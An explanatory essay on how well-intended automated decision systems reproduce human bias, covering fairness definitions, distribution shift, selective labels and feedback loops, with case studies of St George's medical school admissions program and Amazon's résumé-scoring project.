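# How well-intentioned AI deployments reproduce human bias

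## What neutrality would mean for a learned system, and how such systems change

Algorithmic bias usually means that software treats some groups worse than others without good reason. Employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use software to score, rank or select people. Many adopted it with decent motives, because human judges are inconsistent and some are prejudiced, while a program applies one rule to every case. Most such software is now a learned system, which means that a program fits the decision rule to past examples, called training data, instead of a person writing it out in full. Training data about people tends to record what other people decided.

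In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum traced unfairness in software to three sources. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the design. For example, if a screen has room for only a few flights, the airline at the top of the list benefits. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the population or setting no longer matches what the designers expected.

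The US standards agency NIST published a later scheme in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). It distinguishes systemic bias (institutions whose ordinary rules favour some groups, with or without conscious prejudice), statistical and computational bias (unrepresentative samples and other systematic errors) and human bias (the mental shortcuts of the people who build a system or read its output). The two schemes classify some biases differently. For instance, NIST puts feedback loops under statistical bias, while Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably have called them emergent.

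### Fitting a rule to past decisions

Suppose a firm wants help choosing apprentices and has kept records of six earlier applicants.

| Applicant | Test mark out of 10 | Gap of a year or more in work history | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | no | yes |
| B | 8 | no | yes |
| C | 7 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | yes | no |
| E | 3 | yes | no |
| F | 2 | yes | no |

The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that the system will learn to predict. The two middle columns are features, the facts it may use. A simple fitting program gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to score each applicant, and compares that score with the label, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The first weights are arbitrary, so the scores are bad. The program then adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the total error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. The firm uses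 the resulting formula to score new applicants, and interviews those who score above a threshold, say 0.5. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) fits most automated decisions about people into this sequence of features, prediction, threshold and decision. In the simple version here, someone at the firm, not the fitting program, picks the threshold.

The firm wants to know who will do good work, but the table has no column for that. The "hired" column is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of another, and it records a manager's opinion. If the manager disliked applicants with gaps in their work history, a system that predicts the label perfectly will reproduce that dislike. Proxies can also arise by accident. The table has no column for sex, but if women in the area take most of the parental leave, the column for gaps carries a fair amount of information about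 sex.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Two rules fit all six records: "hire anyone with a mark of 6 or more" and "hire anyone without a gap". Applicant G has a mark of 9 and a gap of two years. G would be hired under the first rule but rejected under the second, and nothing in the table favours either rule. A thousand more records like these six would not change that.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, made the general argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). A small example shows why it holds. If marks are either high or low and gaps are either present or absent, there are four kinds of applicant. A rule accepts or rejects each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The records settle the answer for two kinds (high marks without a gap, low marks with one), which leaves four rules. Two of them accept G and two reject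 G. The split is always even, because for every rule that accepts an unseen kind, there is another that rejects it and is otherwise identical. A learner that admits every possible rule and prefers none can therefore only repeat the cases it already has. To classify a new case, it needs some basis other than agreement with the examples for preferring one rule to another, and Mitchell called any such basis a bias.

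A preference for simple rules and a restriction to weighted sums are both biases in this sense. Many standard programs are also designed to keep weights small, and on this table such a program would split the weight between the mark and the gap. G would then lose points for the gap, although nobody at the firm decided that gaps should count.

A learned system with no bias in Mitchell's sense would be useless, but that has little to do with whether it treats people fairly. Statisticians use "bias" in another technical sense. Schwartz and colleagues explain that a result is biased if its errors lean systematically in one direction, whereas random errors balance out on average. Unfair treatment of a group is distinct from both, and identifying it requires a moral or legal judgement that a formula can't provide. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) adds that unequal treatment need not be unfair.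 For example, few would object to a clinic that screens older patients more often for a disease of old age.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

People who promise a neutral system may mean that nobody intends to discriminate. The apprentice firm is neutral in that sense, but US law has long considered more than intent. Schwartz and colleagues describe two kinds of unlawful discrimination: disparate treatment, where someone is treated worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group.

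Or they may mean that the system does not use race or sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this anti-classification and extends the ban to proxies. That is hard to satisfy, because even an ordinary column about work history can be a proxy. The paper argues that the ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

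Applying the same rule to everyone is the easiest meaning of neutrality to satisfy, since almost any program does it. The rule against employment gaps, for example, applies to every applicant. An employer's standard test may also shut out a person with a disability who could do the job, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that this may go unnoticed when groups have equal average scores.

Equal error rates are harder to define because there are several kinds of error rate. One example is a system that flags insurance claims for investigation. The setting comes from *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), but the numbers here are invented.

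| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of claims that truly are fraudulent, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The system wrongly flags 90 claims, and there are three ways to turn that into a percentage:

- The false positive rate divides by the legitimate claims: 90 out of 900, or 10%.
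- The false positive share divides by all claims: 90 out of 1,000, or 9%.
- The false discovery rate divides by the flagged claims: 90 out of 170, or about 53%.

There is also a false negative rate for the frauds that slip through, here 20 out of 100.

A newspaper could report any of the three listed figures as the share "wrongly flagged", and in real systems they can differ much more. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. For the 2020 scores, with the riskiest tenth of patients flagged, the false positive share was 8.6%, the false positive rate 8.8% and the false discovery rate about 86%. Most of the gap comes from the low base rate of 3%.

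Asking for equal error rates means asking for one of these figures to match across groups, and it matters which one. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) divides them into two kinds. Some start from the truth, such as the share of honest claimants whom the system flags. Others start from the decision, such as the share of flagged claimants who are honest. An honest claimant has reason to care about the first kind, while an investigator who visits flagged claimants will notice the second.

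Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness. One reason for doubt is that a group's false positive rate depends on how many of its honest members are near the threshold, so two groups can have different rates even when the system scores everyone accurately. The main alternative to equal error rates is calibration, which requires that the same score go with the same average outcome in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel think calibration is generally desirable but does not guarantee equitable decisions.

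The last meaning is equal outcomes, where the system selects the same share of each group. US enforcement agencies use a rough version of this test, generally treating a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. A firm that interviews 50% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants would fail, because the women's rate is only 70% of the men's. A system can rarely be neutral in all these senses at once, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair model of welfare fraud.

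### How a deployed system changes

A system's error rates will change after launch, and this can happen even if nobody alters the software. The Veterans score uses weights fitted to records from 2016. When Kolla and colleagues applied the same weights to each year's patients up to 2020, the false discovery rate rose from about 82% to 86%. The false positive rate rose by a third of a percentage point, which meant 18,288 more false positives in a population of over five million. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic. Then office visits, hospital stays and the use of telehealth all shifted, and the outcome became rarer. A system that always flags the riskiest tenth will flag more people wrongly when fewer people are truly at risk. Such a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift.

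A shift can affect some groups more than others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, fitted models to operations at veterans' hospitals in 2013 and followed them through 2023, over 1.7 million operations in all. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Without updates, all three developed a wider gap in accuracy between women and men. In the pneumonia model, however, the gap in calibration narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady, a decline that anyone monitoring only the gap would have missed.

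The obvious remedy is to update the model. Davis and colleagues tried a mild form of this, adjusting the models' outputs to fit recent cases whenever calibration worsened. The adjustments returned the accuracy gap between women and men to roughly its starting size for readmission, helped somewhat for death, and did not help for pneumonia. Calibration in the pneumonia model improved more for men, who made up about nine in ten of the cases, so the gap between the sexes ended up larger than it would have been without the updates.

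Retraining a system on newer data carries an extra risk when the system's own decisions determine which data exist. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In this problem, called selective labels, outcomes are known only for the people who were selected, so mistakes about everyone else go undetected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned for the hearing, which is one of the outcomes a bail-risk score is supposed to predict. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates labels that exist but stay hidden, such as an illness nobody tested for, from labels that never come into being, such as repayment of a loan nobody made. In both cases, comparing groups only among the people accepted is naive, and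 filling in the missing labels with another model's predictions can amplify bias.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example of retraining that strengthens a bias. Nine in ten loan applicants are of one type, one in ten are of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which can favour the rarer type or, at zero, favour neither. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, fitting the model would set the weight to zero. But a lender that starts with any preference for the rarer type accepts only that type, sees only that those applicants repay, and on retraining raises the weight to the highest value the model allows, even though the applicants have not changed. The model is very restricted, and real lenders have more information, but the example shows that retraining on new data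 cannot be relied on to correct a bias when earlier decisions determined which data was collected.

Some systems, such as recommender systems, do this continuously. They choose the videos, songs or products a person sees and update on clicks and viewing time, which they can collect only for items they have shown. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reports that developers usually test remedies for bias on a single fixed set of data. Of the 347 papers screened, 24 tested a remedy through repeated rounds of updating.

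Staff can also change a system without refitting it, by deleting a feature, adding a handwritten exception or moving the threshold. If the insurer above lowers its threshold and catches 95 of the 100 frauds instead of 80, it may also flag 270 legitimate claims instead of 90. The false positive rate would then triple to 30%, although every claim's score would stay the same.

People also adapt to the system. Applicants learn what it rewards, and the officials who read its scores may come to rely on them or ignore them. Schwartz and colleagues note that the teams behind such systems often misjudge how others will use them and what human oversight can accomplish.

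Retraining, live updating and manual edits are choices made by the developer or the organisation running the system, whereas shifts in the population and in people's behaviour happen without such a decision. The distinction is not sharp, because leaving a model alone is also a choice, and deciding to retrain does not determine what the new data will contain.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

A feedback loop exists when a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by what the decision changes.

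| Loop | What the decision alters | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation: the data under-represent part of the population |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical: real differences that past treatment produced |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement: records fit some groups less well than others |
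| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring system gets results only for people the firm hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result the system was predicting | A borrower rated as risky pays a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier | Measurement |

Selective labels belong in the fourth row. Retraining creates a loop only if the system's decisions affect which new cases enter the data. Lending can contain all five loops at once, which makes their combined effect hard to predict.

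Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial" for feedback loops in which the people being judged respond strategically. When a college publishes its admission rule, one student might study harder and learn more, while another only drills for the entrance test and raises just the score. The college may be unable to tell the two apart.

The best-known feedback loops are runaway ones, such as police returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate, but a loop can also stabilise or even correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, where it stabilised. In another run, both groups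 were equally interested, but the platform initially underestimated one group's interest. The loop corrected this error almost completely, because each round of recommendations brought in accurate new information about what people clicked on.

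## A London medical school's admissions program, 1979 to 1986

In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 150 places a year and roughly 2,000 applicants for them. Assessors read the application forms, rejected about three-quarters and called the rest for interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that about 70% of interviewees got an offer. Most unsuccessful applicants were therefore rejected on paper, before anyone at the school had met them.

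Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors and thought a computer could do this part of the job. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* gives saving time as his main motive. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff judged the forms, since a program would evaluate every applicant in the same way. The program did so, but it also gave women slightly worse scores than men with identical forms, and gave much worse scores to people whose names did not sound European.

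### Copying the panel

The best evidence on how Franglen worked is *Medical school admissions* (1988), a report by the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes its main passages. Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted his program to match them, taking account of academic performance and everything else that counted in selection. In 1979 the school had the assessors and the computer grade the same applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program made all the first selections.

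The program used the form that applicants sent to the Universities Central Council on Admissions, the national clearing house for applications. The form had no question about race, so the school inferred race from surname and place of birth, and sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". This method must have misclassified some people. The surname of Aggrey Burke, one of the two lecturers who later reported the program, would not have indicated his race, though his birthplace, Jamaica, might have.

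The program then combined the details into a single score, which determined who got an interview. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three on average. In his memoir *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, the other lecturer, describes a test that fits those figures. He writes that a clerk entered one applicant's details as a white man and got a score of 19, which meant an interview. When the clerk entered the same details as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The difference is 18 points, the sum of the two penalties. Lower scores were evidently better, so the penalties were points added, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points taken off.

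A penalty like this changes the result only for applicants near the threshold. An outstanding applicant could still get an interview with 15 penalty points, and a weak one would have been rejected anyway. This helps explain why a large penalty altered a fairly small share of decisions. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers.

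Several later accounts describe the program as machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) calls the old admission files the program's training data, and *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (Buckley, 2016) says the program had "learnt to discriminate". The Commission's report describes a more manual process, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that the programmer consciously added negative weights for "female" and "non-Caucasian". Strictly speaking, St George's did not use a learned system, because a person wrote the whole rule.

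Franglen's method had the same problem, though, because he did by hand what the fitting program did in the apprentice example, with the panel's decisions as his labels. Copying any regular habit of the panel improves the match, whether the habit is a respect for good chemistry grades or a dislike of foreign names, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. The main difference is that Franglen had to put in the penalty for non-Caucasian applicants himself, while software that fits its own weights can arrive at an equivalent penalty without anyone choosing or noticing it. This can sometimes happen even after developers remove sex or race from the inputs, as Amazon's résumé-scoring project later showed.

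### What 90 to 95% agreement measured

The school took the 1979 trial, in which the program agreed with the selection panel 95% of the time, as proof that the program could replace human selectors. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The panel rejected three-quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time.

An invented example shows a worse problem. Suppose 2,000 people, 400 of them from an ethnic minority, apply for 500 interviews, and the minority and majority applicants are equally well qualified. An unprejudiced panel would interview a quarter of each group, or 400 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. The actual panel turns away 60 of those 100 and interviews 60 more people from the majority instead. We can compare three programs with that panel, assuming that they differ from it only in how they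 treat the minority.

| Program | Majority applicants interviewed, of 1,600 | Minority applicants interviewed, of 400 | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel exactly | 460 | 40 | 100% |
| Rejects every minority applicant | 500 | 0 | 96% |
| Ignores race | 400 | 100 | 94% |

The fair program agrees with the panel least. It differs on 120 of the 2,000 decisions, because it interviews the 60 minority applicants whom the panel unfairly rejected and rejects the 60 people who took their places. The program that rejects every minority applicant differs on only 80. Anyone who chose among the three by their agreement with the panel would pick the exact copy or, if that were unavailable, the one that rejects every minority applicant.

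Agreement with past decisions therefore measures how faithfully a program copies the people who made them. It is a reasonable test of quality only if those people judged well, and at St George's nobody had checked. Adjusting a program to raise the figure, as Franglen did, will tend to put the panel's prejudices in. (Lowry and Macpherson call the 90 to 95% a correlation with the panel's gradings, not a rate of agreement. These are different statistics, but a correlation would also be highest for a program that reproduced the panel's grades, prejudice included.)

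Lowry and Macpherson claim that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. This is probably mostly right, since the Commission concluded that the selectors had already been discriminating. The agreement figure can't establish it, however, because a program much more prejudiced than the panel could have scored just as well. The program may also have changed how the bias was distributed. Assessors presumably varied in their prejudices, so an applicant with a foreign name had some chance of a fair-minded reader. The inconsistency that Franglen had wanted to remove might therefore have helped these applicants. Once the program made every first selection, it applied the same penalty to all of them, every year.

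A better check would have been to see whether the students the panel chose did well later. The selective labels problem would still have applied, because the school never saw results for the people the panel turned away. Collier eventually ran a test that didn't require outcome data. He changed the sex and ethnicity on one form, left everything else alone, and looked at the score.

### Why it lasted four years

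From the outside, St George's looked better than its rivals. About 12% of its students had names that did not sound European, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring because of what it might imply about the other schools. They also pointed out that one can learn little from the make-up of a student body without knowing the make-up of the applicants. In the 1980s, the admissions service did not record applicants' race. A school could admit more minority students than average and still reject many others it should have interviewed.

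Many of the minority students came in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after school exam results come out. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came in this way, compared with 11% of the Caucasian ones. These students had the grades, so they got in at the end of the process despite the penalty at the start. Their presence at the school made it look as if there was nothing to investigate. The gap between the two groups was a warning sign, but someone would have had to sort entrants by both race and route to find it.

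Accounts differ on who knew what was in the program. According to Younge, the school said it had no idea race was a factor and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. But Collier writes that a senior committee examined the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong, and IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review, some years into its use, in which staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen reassured them that he had derived the rules from past admissions and that they would have only a marginal effect. If he believed this, he was treating a rule's fit with the panel's past behaviour as a reason to keep it.

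A junior administrator, William Evans, had also raised concerns in 1984. Collier cites a confidential memo in which Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". So at least two people in the admissions office knew of the concern two years before it became public. The Commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report it.

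### The complaint and the Commission's findings

Burke, a psychiatrist, and Collier, a clinical pharmacologist, had published a paper in 1986 on racial and sexual discrimination in admissions to London's medical schools. The Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* recounts that they had no records of ethnicity, so they went through the names of students who sat their final exams in June 1982. Collier had meanwhile grown curious about a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed. He wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected students and got one reply, which did not answer the question. The dean told him in the corridor that Collier would not understand the program.

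In November 1986 Collier walked past an open office door and saw Evans using the admissions program. The screen showed questions about the applicant's sex and ethnicity, and Collier asked Evans to change the answers. Franglen happened to come in, and Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." Collier took this as confirmation, although it is unclear whether Franglen meant an earlier version of the program or the panel that preceded it. Burke and Collier wrote to the Commission the next day. Many of Collier's colleagues shunned him afterwards and told him he would never be a professor. He became one some years later and received a public apology.

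The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). The Commission did not think St George's was exceptional. Buckley quotes a spokesperson who saw "no reason to believe" that its selectors discriminated more than selectors elsewhere.

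The evidence of bias at St George's was unusually clear because the program's penalties were written down as numbers, and anyone with access could run the same form twice, changing only the applicant's sex or ethnicity. When a human panel turns down an applicant with a foreign name, its members can point to a dull personal statement or a weak reference, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the form. Burke and Collier's earlier study could show differences between schools, but a school could reply that different people had applied to it. IEEE Spectrum even says that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a computer program. The program's simplicity mattered just as much. A system with thousands of weights, none of them labelled "non-Caucasian", would have been much harder to read, though Collier's test of changing an applicant's sex and ethnicity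 and comparing the scores could still have worked.

The Commission's recommendations, which Lowry and Macpherson summarise, mostly concerned the people involved in selection. It said that all of them should find out what any program they use contains, that staff should be trained to recognise the risk of discrimination, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national application form to include a question about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require identifying them, but without that information nobody could compare the racial origins of applicants with those of the students admitted.

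The Commission chose not to serve the school with a formal notice ordering it to stop discriminating. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, scrapped the program and tried to contact people who might have suffered from it. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected, a small number given that an estimated up to 60 applicants a year had missed interviews. By then, many of the others had presumably trained elsewhere or given up on medicine.

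The national admissions services began recording the ethnicity of home applicants in 1990, which was probably the most lasting result of the case. Scrapping the program could not achieve much by itself, because the panel it imitated had made nearly the same choices. The National Union of Students still believed in 1995 that selectors discriminated, and Younge thought this unsurprising for the same reason. In support of that suspicion, McManus and Richards (1995) reported in *Skewed selection needs rethink* that among 5,553 applicants for entry in 1991, those from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted than white applicants with equal grades. They called for anonymous application forms, which would have withheld the surnames St George's had used to infer race.

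## Amazon's résumé-scoring project, 2014 to 2017

Amazon's engineers apparently never wrote a penalty against women into their software, as someone had done by hand at St George's, but the software they trained marked women down anyway. Almost everything public about the project comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which is based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project.

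### What Reuters reported

In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building software to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. The company was growing very fast, and its workforce more than tripled in the three years after June 2015, to 575,700. One source said that people wanted to feed in 100 résumés, after which "it will spit out the top five, and we'll hire those". None of the sources mentioned fairness as an aim, so the project was well-intentioned mainly in that nobody accused its builders of wanting to disadvantage women.

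The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models covered some 50,000 terms and gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as the ability to write code. That is normal, since a skill that nearly everyone lists can't separate good applicants from bad ones, but it gives incidental wording more influence on the scores. According to one source, the models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés.

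By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

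Bias was only one of the reasons Amazon shut the project down. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources said the results looked almost random when the project ended. A tool that was accurate but unfair to women might have lasted longer.

It is also unclear whether the tool harmed anyone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied on them alone. There is no estimate of missed interviews like the one for St George's. Outsiders could hardly have produced one because people who never get an interview can rarely identify the policy that ruled them out, as the civil liberties lawyer Rachel Goodman pointed out in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018).

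The male majority among past applicants can't fully explain the penalty, though it is the usual explanation. If 900 men and 100 women apply to a firm and it hires a tenth of each, those results give a system trained to predict who gets hired no basis for marking women down. A penalty could arise if managers had hired women at a lower rate, or if the system rated people by their resemblance to past applicants or employees. Goodman assumes the system looked for resemblance to existing engineers, which would practically guarantee a copy of the workforce. Reuters did not report what label the team used, so either is possible. Chance may also have contributed, since a model for one type of job in one place may have been trained on very few résumés containing "women's".

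### Why deleting sex does not remove it

Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that the models used applicants' sex as an input. Other inputs carried the same information, so the models could give weight to those instead.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to a firm, and its managers hire 600 of the men and 300 of the women without considering hobbies. The word "women's" appears on 500 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. "Softball" appears on 350 of those 500, because many of them mention a women's softball team, and on a tenth of the other résumés (50 from women and 100 from men). A program then fits a model to the hiring decisions to predict each applicant's chance of being hired. It first uses sex, "women's" and "softball" as inputs, then drops sex, and then drops "women's" as well.

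| Inputs | Points for being female | Points for "women's" | Points for "softball" | Average score, men | Average score, women | Men scoring above 40 | Women scoring above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and both words | −30 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Both words | removed | −20 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 100% | 50% |
| "Softball" only | removed | removed | −12 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 90% | 60% |

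When the program has each applicant's sex, it gives the words no weight, because they add nothing to the prediction. When sex is removed, "women's" helps predict who was hired. All 500 applicants with that word are women, and the managers hired 30% of them. The other 1,500 applicants are 1,000 men and 500 women, and the managers hired 750 of them, or 50%. The program therefore scores applicants with the word 20 points lower. "Softball" still has no effect on the score, because among résumés without "women's", the mix of men and women is the same whether or not they mention softball.

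After the word "women's" is deleted, the program starts taking off 12 points for softball, although the managers never cared about softball. Of the 500 people who mention it, 400 are women. The managers hired 180 of the 500, or 36%, compared with 48% of everyone else.

The deletions narrow the gap in average scores from 30 points to 10 and then to 3.6. But if the firm interviews everyone who scores above 40, it will still interview 90% of the men and only 60% of the women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, well below the four-fifths that US agencies look for. The firm could delete "softball" too, but a real résumé contains hundreds of other words, and many weak clues together can reveal more than a single strong one.

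Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how far this goes in practice. They took 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms and paired men with women with similar experience, education and skills. They then trained classifiers to predict each applicant's gender. The percentages below give the chance that a classifier, shown one woman's résumé and one man's, correctly picks the woman's, where random guessing would score 50%.

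| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word-counting model | 85% |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word-counting model | 78% |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word-counting model | 75% |
| Also hobbies | Word-counting model | 75% |
| The same as above | Neural language model | 82% |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing features | Neural language model | 78% |
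| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | Neural language model | 72% |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | Neural language model | 54% |

So a better classifier undid most of the effect of the first deletions. The last three rows probably make deletion look more effective than it is, because the researchers did not retrain the classifier after each round. Retraining would have let it rely more on the remaining clues, as the program above did with "softball".

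Heavy deletion also makes predictions less accurate. Parasurama and Sedoc trained another model to predict which applicants got a callback from the employer. They could reduce gender detection to about 70% without hurting the callback predictions, but further deletion made those predictions worse. Some of that loss might be welcome, because if the recruiters favoured men, a model that can't detect gender will be worse at predicting their decisions.

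Newer studies also found that anonymised résumés can reveal gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added stereotyped hobbies, activities and languages to anonymised résumés. Language models of the kind some employers now use for screening could infer gender from the hobbies and activities. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gender easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and the removal of gendered wording. Words such as *ergebnisorientiert* ("results-oriented") still revealed it. Ethnicity was much harder to recover from these résumés, so how much anonymisation hides depends on the trait and on the documents.

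A system that could work out an applicant's sex won't necessarily use it to score them. In the example, the system subtracted points for the words only because the managers had favoured men. If the managers had hired 45% of each sex, every weight in the table would have been zero.

### Retraining on the people a firm selected

Hiring has the same selective labels problem as lending and bail, because a firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Newer records have this gap too, so retraining on them may not be a better remedy than deleting words.

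Suppose the firm in the example uses the second version of its program and interviews only people who score above 40. Nobody with "women's" on a résumé gets an interview, so a year later the firm has no new outcomes for these applicants. If its engineers add everyone except the rejected applicants to the old records, the new data would contain nothing to contradict the penalty, so it would survive. If they instead count everyone rejected as a failure, and the second year's applicants are similar to the first's, the recorded success rate for people with the word would halve from 30% to 15%, and the penalty would rise from 20 points to about 35.

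According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), it is common to count rejected applicants as failures. It is also common to train a system to predict the recruiter's decision, which Franglen did by hand. Both methods treat the recruiter's decision as correct. The economists trained their own models only on people who had been interviewed, and asked what would happen if a system chose some applicants in order to learn about them.

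### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li and colleagues used data from a large American company that was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained two models on the first two years of data, then used them to choose whom to interview from the 2018 and 2019 applicants, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters.

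The first was an ordinary supervised model, meaning one fitted to labelled examples. It ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second started from the same prediction but added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity measures how far an applicant's characteristics are from the average in the training data, giving more weight to characteristics that vary little in those data. Suppose the only characteristic were a theatre degree, and 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. The next theatre graduate would have an unfamiliarity of about 0.31, against 0.003 for anyone else. If 100 of the 1,000 had one, the graduate's figure would be 0.09. The bonus for unfamiliarity therefore shrinks as the firm learns about a type of applicant, and those applicants must then rely on the prediction. Computer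 scientists call this an upper confidence bound method because it ranks people by an optimistic estimate of how good they might be.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
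| Hired if interviewed | unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The ordinary model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic but raised the share who were women. A learned system doesn't always disadvantage the group that was a minority of past applicants, so Amazon's result can't be generalized to other firms.

Both models seem to have chosen much better than the recruiters did, by the firm's own standard. These estimates are also subject to the selective labels problem, because nobody knows how most of the applicants the models chose would have done at interview. Li and colleagues addressed this in three ways. They compared applicants whom the firm had interviewed, estimated the missing results from those of similar people who got interviews, and used the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. If recruiters could spot talent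 that the data did not capture, the strict ones should have picked better people, but the applicants they picked were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient recruiters.

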